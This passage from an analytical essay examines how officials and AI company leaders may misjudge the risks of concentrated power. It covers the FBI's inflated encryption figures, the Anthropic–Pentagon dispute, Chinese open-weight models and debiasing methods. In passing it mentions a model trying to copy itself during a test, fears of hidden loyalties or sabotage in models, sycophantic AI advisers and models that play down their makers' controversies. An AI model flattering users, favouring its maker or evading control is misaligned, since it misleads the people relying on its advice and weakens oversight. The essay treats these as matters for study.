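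The second case concerns encryption. For years the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) argued that investigators with warrants could not get into encrypted phones, and it wanted technology companies to provide a way in. Its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly said that the bureau had failed to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and that one internal estimate was about 1,200. The FBI admitted that programming errors had caused it to count some phones more than once across three databases.

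The original mistake therefore seems to have been unintentional, and nobody has shown that Wray knew the figure was wrong. Bias may explain why the mistake lasted. The bureau's leaders had little reason to ask whether the number was too high, because it supported what they already believed and wanted Congress to believe. If the databases had produced a figure of 200, somebody would probably have checked them sooner.

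An earlier dispute gives more direct evidence of motive. In 2016 the FBI went to court to force Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The Justice Department's inspector general found in March 2018 that the bureau's leaders had not given false testimony about the matter. But the unit responsible had not asked all its colleagues for help before the bureau went to court, and one of those colleagues knew a contractor who had almost finished developing a way into the phone. When the contractor succeeded, one unit chief was unhappy that the case against Apple could not continue. An official who wants a legal precedent has a reason not to search hard for another solution, and may not be aware of it.

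The two cases show that an exaggeration can last for years when the evidence is secret or nobody outside the agency can do the counting. They don't show how often governments exaggerate, because people remember them for how wrong the numbers were, while accurate warnings attract less attention. The chance of an AI-enabled coup is also much harder to estimate than the number of missiles or phones.

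### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and to have the defense secretary give the program's supplies top priority in procurement. Several companies could have received contracts without merging, but the executive branch would have chosen them and become their most important customer.

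The commission assumed in its recommendation that the United States was in a race to AGI, but gave the public little evidence that China was running a comparable program. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and mainly wanted to use AI as a tool. The committee released its own investigation the same day, and *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes its conclusion that both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority. Both accounts can be true, because a country can want the best AI industry without a crash program to build AGI. China could also have a secret program, or start one because America had started one.

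Some people support a single AGI project because they think one is inevitable and that it is better to shape it early. Forethought responds to the three usual arguments that a single project is inevitable. The first is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and still cover their costs.

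The second argument is that a project whose AI improves itself will get so far ahead that no other project matters. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. They could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. The third argument is that governments will insist on being involved for national security reasons, which is true, but they can do this through contracts and partnerships, as they do with other weapons.

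Forethought also points out a complication in the usual argument about China. A larger American lead would allow more time for safety work at the critical moment. But if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop and use that time. The public would have accepted that there was an emergency, and anyone who wanted to pause would have to argue that it was over.

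The two researchers tentatively oppose merging projects, partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who put it much higher could weigh the same considerations and favor a single project without being biased. But an official who would run that project should be especially careful about relying on a high estimate.

A project could also have much less power than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. In one of Forethought's designs, the government's project would only carry out the first stage of training and test for safety. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. An official who wants centralization for safety should find this design almost as attractive as full control, so one who finds it pointless may have another motive.

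Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government without anyone having chosen that outcome. Most of the people it ruled would never have voted for the officials who approved the project.

### Anthropic and the US defense department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War, each accused the other of claiming too much power over military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

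American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means to enforce the bans.

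Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category for suppliers that might endanger sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

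After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to him as commander-in-chief. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

Both sides warned about concentrated power, and each saw it in the other. The department's principle is sound, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and needing a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation puts an army at risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to either ban. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have ended any veto.

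Anthropic's principle is also sound, because "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is older than the technology and the government can interpret it in secret. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the bans would have limited it little in practice, and the dispute was really about who should decide. A company's contract is also an unreliable way to protect citizens, since a rival can sign one without the restriction.

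Anthropic had interests on both sides. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that refusing could lose it contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But refusing also protected its reputation as the responsible developer and its influence over how the military used its models.

The department's official reason was fear of sabotage. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations, and that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He attributed the growing risk to the negotiations, including the company's terms and its increasingly hostile tone in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic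 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, based on media reports in the court record. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

The department's behavior doesn't fit this fear well. Days before the label, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. It later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

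When someone's stated view conflicts with their private plans, it suggests that they are misstating their view strategically more than that they have a self-serving bias. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Still, a buyer who distrusts a supplier can keep negotiating for terms that would remove the distrust. Michael may also have come to see a threat because the negotiations had angered him, which would be closer to bias.

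The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result in September, under a broader law. By two votes to one, it upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law applied to what Anthropic did, whatever its motives. The company couldn't alter a model already in use, but it shaped the next one through training, and the military would always need newer models. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. It accepted that the need for speed allowed the department to exclude the company before hearing its objections.

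Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her calling the label "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May. In her dissent, she objected that openly enforcing a contract isn't sabotage, and that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The second objection matters most for the risk of concentrated power, because if the government can label a supplier a security threat for refusing a use of AI, the officials who want that use also control the penalty for refusing it.

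Some people who had experience of the department but less to gain from the label also opposed it. The Clearinghouse lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. These people chose to come forward, so they may not be typical. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

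### The House report on Chinese models

Legislators also declare threats, though they usually have less to gain from secret programs than the executive does. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The chairs conclude that China distributes open weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent. They also warn that Chinese models may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss.

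There is good evidence that American companies use Chinese AI models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months.

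The evidence of danger is weaker. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees conceded that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. A carrier may need its foreign supplier for years of maintenance and updates, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer disappears. A hidden loyalty in the weights would still be dangerous. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence, which the public can't judge.

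The chairs seem to have reached part of their conclusion early. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's April announcement of the investigation, already quoted the claim that these companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure". Investigators often begin with a suspicion, and this one may be correct, but people who have publicly taken a side tend to read later evidence in its favor.

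The first group of recommendations calls for building American models that companies can download and adapt. This would spread access to AI, so a desire for government control doesn't fully explain the remedies. It would also help American industry, and the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. One way to check their concern about hidden behavior would be to ask whether they would support testing American models just as strictly for loyalty to an American executive or president.

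Chinese commentators have made their own accusation of bias. In August, the Global Times article *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and attributed it to fear of losing technological dominance. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which benefits if foreigners keep using the models, so readers have the same reason to be cautious about this claim as about the chairs' claim.

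### How China and Britain describe the danger

China's government openly discusses concentrated power, but mostly as something other countries and companies might have. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The complaint is reasonable given American limits on chip sales, but it also serves China's interests.

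China's 2015 National Security Law defines national security partly as the absence of threats to the state's power to govern. Rules from 2023 forbid public AI services from generating content that incites people to subvert that power. Under the law's definition, someone who used AI to organize opposition to the ruling party could count as a security threat, while the party's own unchecked use of AI would not. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese officials accept this view of security, since an official who publicly disagreed would be in danger.

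Chinese authorities have paid some attention to misalignment. A national framework for AI safety mentioned the possible loss of human control in 2024, and a 2025 revision gave it more attention. The remedy, closer state supervision of developers, suits the government, but many Western researchers who don't stand to gain from that supervision also fear losing control of AI.

Britain's priorities changed less sharply. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasized weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. It announced a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the interior ministry, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias and freedom of speech can involve the government's own use of AI, while criminal misuse involves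 use by other people. But an institute with limited staff has to specialize, other British regulators handle discrimination, and the institute continued to study loss of control.

### Evidence against a simple story

Governments do not exaggerate every danger that could justify more control. Some resisted warnings about misalignment when regulation looked costly. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, a year before he signed the milder SB 53.

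Each of these decisions gave up power over AI companies. Governments also want growth, tax revenue and an advantage over rivals, and a misalignment rule can threaten all of these. The Trump administration's reluctance to regulate developers and its insistence on unrestricted military use both leave the executive freer to use powerful AI soon. But one could easily invent a similar explanation for any combination of policies, and officials may simply have judged that early rules would do more harm than good.

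Some governments have restricted their own use of AI. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places.

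These limits could put a government at a disadvantage in a crisis, so they are evidence that officials sometimes take the risks of their own power seriously. But the limits vary in strength. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, and no inspectors verify the nuclear statement. The AI Act binds police forces by law but exempts systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, the areas outsiders can see least.

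Secret threats can also be real, and officials sometimes underestimate them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then built a vast secret program to develop them. Western intelligence agencies suspected it but didn't grasp its size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Anyone who had dismissed their suspicions because defense officials benefited from them would have been badly wrong.

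## Methods for correcting one's own judgment

The Soviet biological weapons program illustrates why rejecting every convenient conclusion is a poor way to correct for a personal stake. A better method would lead people to weigh the evidence as they would without the stake, and let them keep the convenient conclusion if the evidence supported it. Psychologists have tested several such methods, mostly on students. The more successful ones give people a specific task, such as writing down an objection, while general appeals to be fair do very little.

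### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) attributed several biases to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read one study that found it deters murder and one that found it doesn't. People usually find more flaws in the study they dislike. Asking some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible hardly helped. The researchers asked others to check at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this group no longer favored its own side.

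Someone who already feels objective can follow an instruction to be fair without changing how they judge. Asking how they would have judged a piece of work if it had reached the opposite result is harder to dismiss, because it makes them compare two reactions to the same work.

People's estimates drift toward a number they have just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts' estimates drifted less when they listed arguments against the number. The same exercise could help a minister whose adviser opens a meeting by putting the chance of a coup at 1%.

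Suppose a company's researchers report that a model tried to copy itself during a test, and the chief executive concludes that only the most careful company should train such models. The executive could imagine that an equally artificial test had shown the model obeying an unlawful order from the chief executive, and ask whether that would have been enough to conclude that the company's power needed limits. If the executive would have called the second test unrealistic, the first deserves the same doubt. The exercise exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show which standard is right, or how bad autocracy would be compared with a misaligned AI.

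### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In a 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students bargain as opposing litigants. In 23 of the pairs, they asked both sides to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26, and legal fees in the 23 pairs were about half as high.

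The result is encouraging but imprecise. With so few pairs, the data are still consistent with a remaining gap of up to about $17,000. The instructions also told students that judges often award plaintiffs less than they expect and make defendants pay more than they expect, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses. That hint probably wasn't enough by itself to produce the result, though, since telling litigants about the bias had made no difference in an earlier experiment.

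A chief executive who wants to keep the company's best model in-house could first write a similar list of weaknesses in the case for doing so. The list might include that rivals will have an equally good model in four months, or that the board has never overruled the chief executive. Students in the experiment had no reason to slant their lists to influence the other side, which never saw them. Companies can't promise that such lists will stay private. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's diary in court, and a leader who expects a lawsuit may prefer not to write the weaknesses down.

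### Answering to an audience with unknown views

Leaders already have to explain themselves to boards, investors and legislatures. Whether this improves their judgment depends on who they expect to answer to and whether they have already taken a position.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 students about four disputed policies, including a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some students answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another student, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or without mentioning their views. Some wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion and some afterwards. Raters scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1, for seeing a single side, to 7, for seeing how many considerations fit together.

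| Expected audience | Score when thoughts came first | Score when opinion came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Students' thinking was most complex when they didn't know the audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position, apparently because they were anticipating objections from any direction. Those who knew the audience's views moved their own opinions toward the audience's, but only if they had written down their thoughts before giving an opinion. Students who had already taken a position thought more simply when they had to answer for it, and mostly looked for reasons why they were right.

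Even 2.05 is a low score, since a 3 requires only that someone recognize two sides. Complex reasoning can also still be wrong. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of such experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) add that the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and ask how people reached their judgment more than whether things turned out well.

These conditions are rare at work. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. AI leaders usually know their audience's views. A chief executive preparing for a committee that worries about terrorism will easily think of reasons for secrecy. Many leaders have also defended a position in public for years, so more questioning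 may only improve their defense of it.

The method should therefore work best on new questions. When a company first suspects that its models could replace most of its security staff, it could tell its executives that they will have to explain their conclusions to a panel, and do so before they read the analysis. The company could draw the panel by lot from a list that includes biosecurity specialists, civil liberties lawyers and historians of coups.

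Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without improving their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, imagine analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. Those who fear blame for missing a weapons program will raise the alarm on weak evidence, and those who fear blame for false alarms will stay silent. If everyone would blame a leader for a terrorist attack but hardly anyone would blame them for a slow loss of outside control, the leader will raise more alarms about misuse without knowing more about it.

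### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in turning advice about bias into procedure. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required American agencies to use structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst counts only the negative ratings and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

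Scoring hypotheses only by the evidence against them is supposed to stop analysts from collecting support for a favorite, but ignoring support creates a different error. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. It loses to a hypothesis that almost no evidence supports, which scores −1 because one piece of evidence mildly contradicts it.

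Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The analysts used twelve clues and each tribe's share of the population to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the most likely tribe, compared with eight of 24 untrained ones. Only three trained analysts took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. The few other experiments on the technique are no more encouraging overall.

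These analysts had nothing to gain from naming a particular tribe, so the trial doesn't show whether the technique would help people who have a stake in the answer. But the trial is a reason not to trust a procedure merely because it looks rigorous. A company could fill in a large table comparing the risks of misalignment and autocracy and still end up with the ranking it started with.

Some simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%. A company could do the same with its executives' forecasts, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. If each of $n$ people makes the same error $b$, plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of their average is

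$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose executives all understate the risk from their own power by 3 percentage points, and their independent random errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. One executive's estimate has an expected squared error of $9 + 36 = 45$. Averaging nine executives' estimates reduces this to $9 + 4 = 13$, but adding more executives cannot bring it below 9. The executives would also agree more closely than before, which could make them more confident in the biased answer.

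### Imagining the power in a rival's hands

Leaders can use role reversal to consider the opposite when judging who should hold power. They ask whether they would accept their own plan if the rival they trust least carried it out.

Suppose a company has a model that can find and exploit flaws in almost any software. The company plans to give access to only 40 users, such as banks and hospitals, so they can repair their systems before criminals attack them. It would choose the users, keep unlimited use for itself and end the restriction when it saw fit. Its leaders consider this clearly responsible.

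Next, they imagine that their least trusted rival has announced the same plan. They would probably ask whether the rival could approve its business partners and turn away its critics, or break into competitors' systems unnoticed. They might demand that an outside body approve the users and see records of the rival's own use, and that the restriction end after six months unless that body renewed it.

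The leaders should then compare all the options as if the rival were in charge, because distrust of the rival alone would count against almost any plan. The table gives invented chances of disaster, in percentage points. It assumes that misuse would be as bad as abuse by the developer, and that open release carries no risk of abuse.

| Option | Misuse | Abuse by own company | Total | Abuse by rival | Total |
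|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Restriction without outside checks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Restriction with outside checks | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |

When the leaders picture themselves in charge, outside checks seem to have no benefit, because they slow urgent repairs and the company hardly needs watching. If the rival were in charge, restricting the model without outside checks would be worse than releasing it openly, but restricting it with checks would be better. Role reversal therefore supports restricting the model, provided there are outside checks.

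The leaders may object that they are different from the rival. This is a good answer if they can name a difference that outsiders can verify and that would outlast a change of leadership, such as a board that has overruled its chief executive. Saying that they care more about safety doesn't meet that standard. They may also have overestimated the danger from the rival, since people sometimes exaggerate how selfish their opponents are. But restriction without checks is better than open release only if the risk of abuse is below 3 points, so the leaders have to justify an estimate that low for their own company.

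There is little direct evidence that role reversal works, and one similar exercise failed. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein reported asking litigants to write the most convincing case they could for their opponents. This didn't help them settle, and if anything their predictions moved further apart. Perhaps people who write out an opponent's arguments also work out how to answer them. Asking what checks the opponent would need is a different task that may work better. The 1995 bargaining experiment offers some indirect support, because students who read the evidence before learning their role were less biased. But a leader already knows which side they are on and can only pretend not to.

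### Forecasts and thresholds written in advance

A leader might promise to share control of the company's best model "once it is safe" and then conclude every year that it isn't safe yet. Tetlock and Mellers list excuses forecasters make when they are wrong: that they were only off on timing, that an unforeseeable shock intervened, or that overestimating the threat was the right mistake to make. Any of these can be true, so a sincere person with a stake in the outcome can easily accept one.

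A written forecast with a number and a date leaves less room for self-serving bias. Nobody can build a record of forecasting coups, but a leader can forecast the small steps that would make one easier. Suppose a leader estimates, for each of ten internal safeguards, a 10% chance that an executive will obtain an exemption from it this year. If executives obtain exemptions from four of them, the leader was probably too trusting. If the 10% estimates were correct and the cases were independent, four or more exemptions would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Tetlock and Mellers mention evidence that even one round of feedback can substantially improve people's judgment of how confident to be in their forecasts.

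A threshold also commits a company to act when a model reaches a set capability. Before training a model, the company might write that if the model can do half the work of the company's security team, no executive may direct the model without an outsider's approval. The executives would then be accepting the limit before they knew how much power they were giving up.

People can obey a written target and still defeat its purpose. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at Heinz whose bonuses depended on earnings growing every year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make growth look steady. AI developers can avoid a target more easily because they write their own thresholds. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised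 to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model under stricter security, Anthropic narrowed the standard for that security so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process the model's weights. A reasonable defense is that such theft is very hard to prevent and that a rule written before the evidence arrives can be a bad one. But insiders are among those most able to steal or tamper with a model for a private seizure of power. Someone who can revise a rule just before it applies will also find the case for revising it most persuasive at that moment.

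One compromise is to let a company revise a threshold only for models it hasn't started training, and to require it to publish what it would have had to do under the old threshold. This lets others see when a revision is convenient for the company, though only outside enforcement can prevent one.

### AI advisers

AI systems have no salary or shares, and they can argue any side on request. A leader could ask one to list a plan's weaknesses or to rewrite the plan with a rival in charge. But AI systems tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes work by Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships, which found that AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

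*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their views. They also trusted those models more and rated them as less biased. A leader who chooses the adviser that seems most objective may therefore choose the most flattering one.

The effect on actual decisions may be smaller. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it examined gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. But chatbots that the researchers made more sycophantic than any ordinary model did not polarize people's choices. The paper also found no clear increase in sycophancy since 2024.

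A leader can reduce a model's tendency to agree with them by having staff submit a plan without revealing who wrote it or which answer they hope for. Staff could then resubmit the plan with the company's name and a rival's swapped. If the facts are otherwise identical and the model's estimate of the risk of abuse rises from 2% to 6%, the names changed the estimate. However, staff still choose which facts to include and may leave out any they overlooked.

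Exchanging the names also helps test whether an AI adviser favors the company that built it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models responded to news stories about their makers and about other companies, and found that some played down their makers' controversies. *Value Leakage* (2026) looked for favoritism in forecasts of whether language models would lead to AGI by 2035. The estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 didn't change when the prompt tagged OpenAI, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the prompt tagged Google. So favoritism isn't universal, but a leader has to test for it in each model and on the question at hand, because a model that is neutral in AGI forecasts might still be biased about its maker's right to control AGI.

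The head of a frontier developer will probably consult the company's own model, trained by people who report to that leader. A minister will probably consult a model made by a company that the minister may need to restrain. The advice can be slanted even if neither company has planted a hidden loyalty in its model. If a company's staff sincerely believe that the most responsible developer should lead, they may train the model to favor that view.

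Consulting AI models from several rival companies can reveal favoritism toward any one of them. It is less likely to reveal an assumption that all the companies share, such as that frontier companies should be the ones to hold dangerous models. Leaders may also refuse to share confidential plans with a rival's model, although they could run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### What an unwilling leader can avoid

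Nobody can make a leader do the "consider the opposite" exercise honestly. A chief executive can list three trivial weaknesses in their own position, or reword a question until an AI adviser gives the desired answer. These exercises also do not prevent strategic misstatement, because someone who is lying already knows the case against what they say.

Because of the bias blind spot, the leaders who most need to correct their judgment may be the least likely to think they need to. An organization can partly get around this by requiring anyone who proposes restricting a model to list the proposal's weaknesses and rewrite it with a rival in charge. Nobody would then have to admit to being biased before doing these exercises.

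Other methods require less goodwill. A board can choose who will question the executives and keep the names secret until the day of questioning. Staff can average forecasts without persuading any forecaster to change their mind. A leader must be willing to sign a threshold, but it can then bind them against their later wishes, as long as someone else controls revisions.

Outsiders can give a company some credit for using these methods, but they can't see how honestly its leaders did so. The exercises may also make a leader more confident in an answer that is still biased. That risk is acceptable when the company can reverse the decision next year. But if the decision could leave nobody able to remove the leader, self-correction is not enough, however sincere, because nobody might be left who could correct a mistake.

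## Outside review and divided authority

When a decision could make a leader impossible to remove, the obvious precaution is to let somebody other than the leader make it. Roman law held in the sixth century that nobody should be judge in their own case, and courts still apply the rule. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a West Virginia judge who had refused to step aside from a coal company's appeal, although the company's chief executive had spent $3 million to help elect him. The judge had examined his own motives and found no bias. The Court didn't dispute that finding, but ruled that he should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too great.

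If AI policy followed this rule, nobody would have to prove that a particular chief executive was biased before giving a decision to someone else. But the rule has drawbacks, and Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls it a "misleading half-truth". Sometimes nobody can avoid breaking it. For example, every American federal judge has an interest in a case about federal judges' pay, but some judge has to hear it. Even when an impartial decision-maker exists, Vermeule weighs impartiality against expertise, independence and the "energy" to act. An outsider may know too little or take too long, and a legislature with full control over judges' pay could use it to punish unwelcome rulings.

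Hardly anyone has a realistic chance of running a frontier AI project, so plenty of people could judge the risk of concentrated power without that particular interest. AI companies therefore can't justify judging it themselves by saying that everyone has a stake. Their expertise is a better justification, because they know the most about their models. As a compromise, developers could do the measuring and people who would not hold the power could decide what to do, but this works only if those people can trust the measurements.

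### Disclosing a conflict and removing it

The mildest remedy is to leave an interested party in place but make it disclose its interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another student who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the students whose advisers gained from high guesses learned about that incentive.

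| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4.00, but students who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher. They were also less accurate on individual jars and earned less than students who didn't know about the conflict.

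The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned. They were strangers playing for small sums, and a company that faces the same regulator every year might be more careful. Disclosure can also help by making people avoid conflicts. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. An executive can likewise sell shares to avoid disclosing a conflict, but can't give up the stake that comes with running the company.

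Changing who hired and paid the reviewers worked much better in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited by private auditors they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with a different system. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programs, 233 of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat joined the new system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

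Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

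The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Many of the old reports were also probably deliberate falsehoods, whereas the worry about AI developers includes sincere error. An agency can remeasure smoke from a chimney, but it can't measure whether a board would resist its chief executive. Still, a reviewer the company didn't choose and doesn't pay has less reason to please it, consciously or not.

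### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

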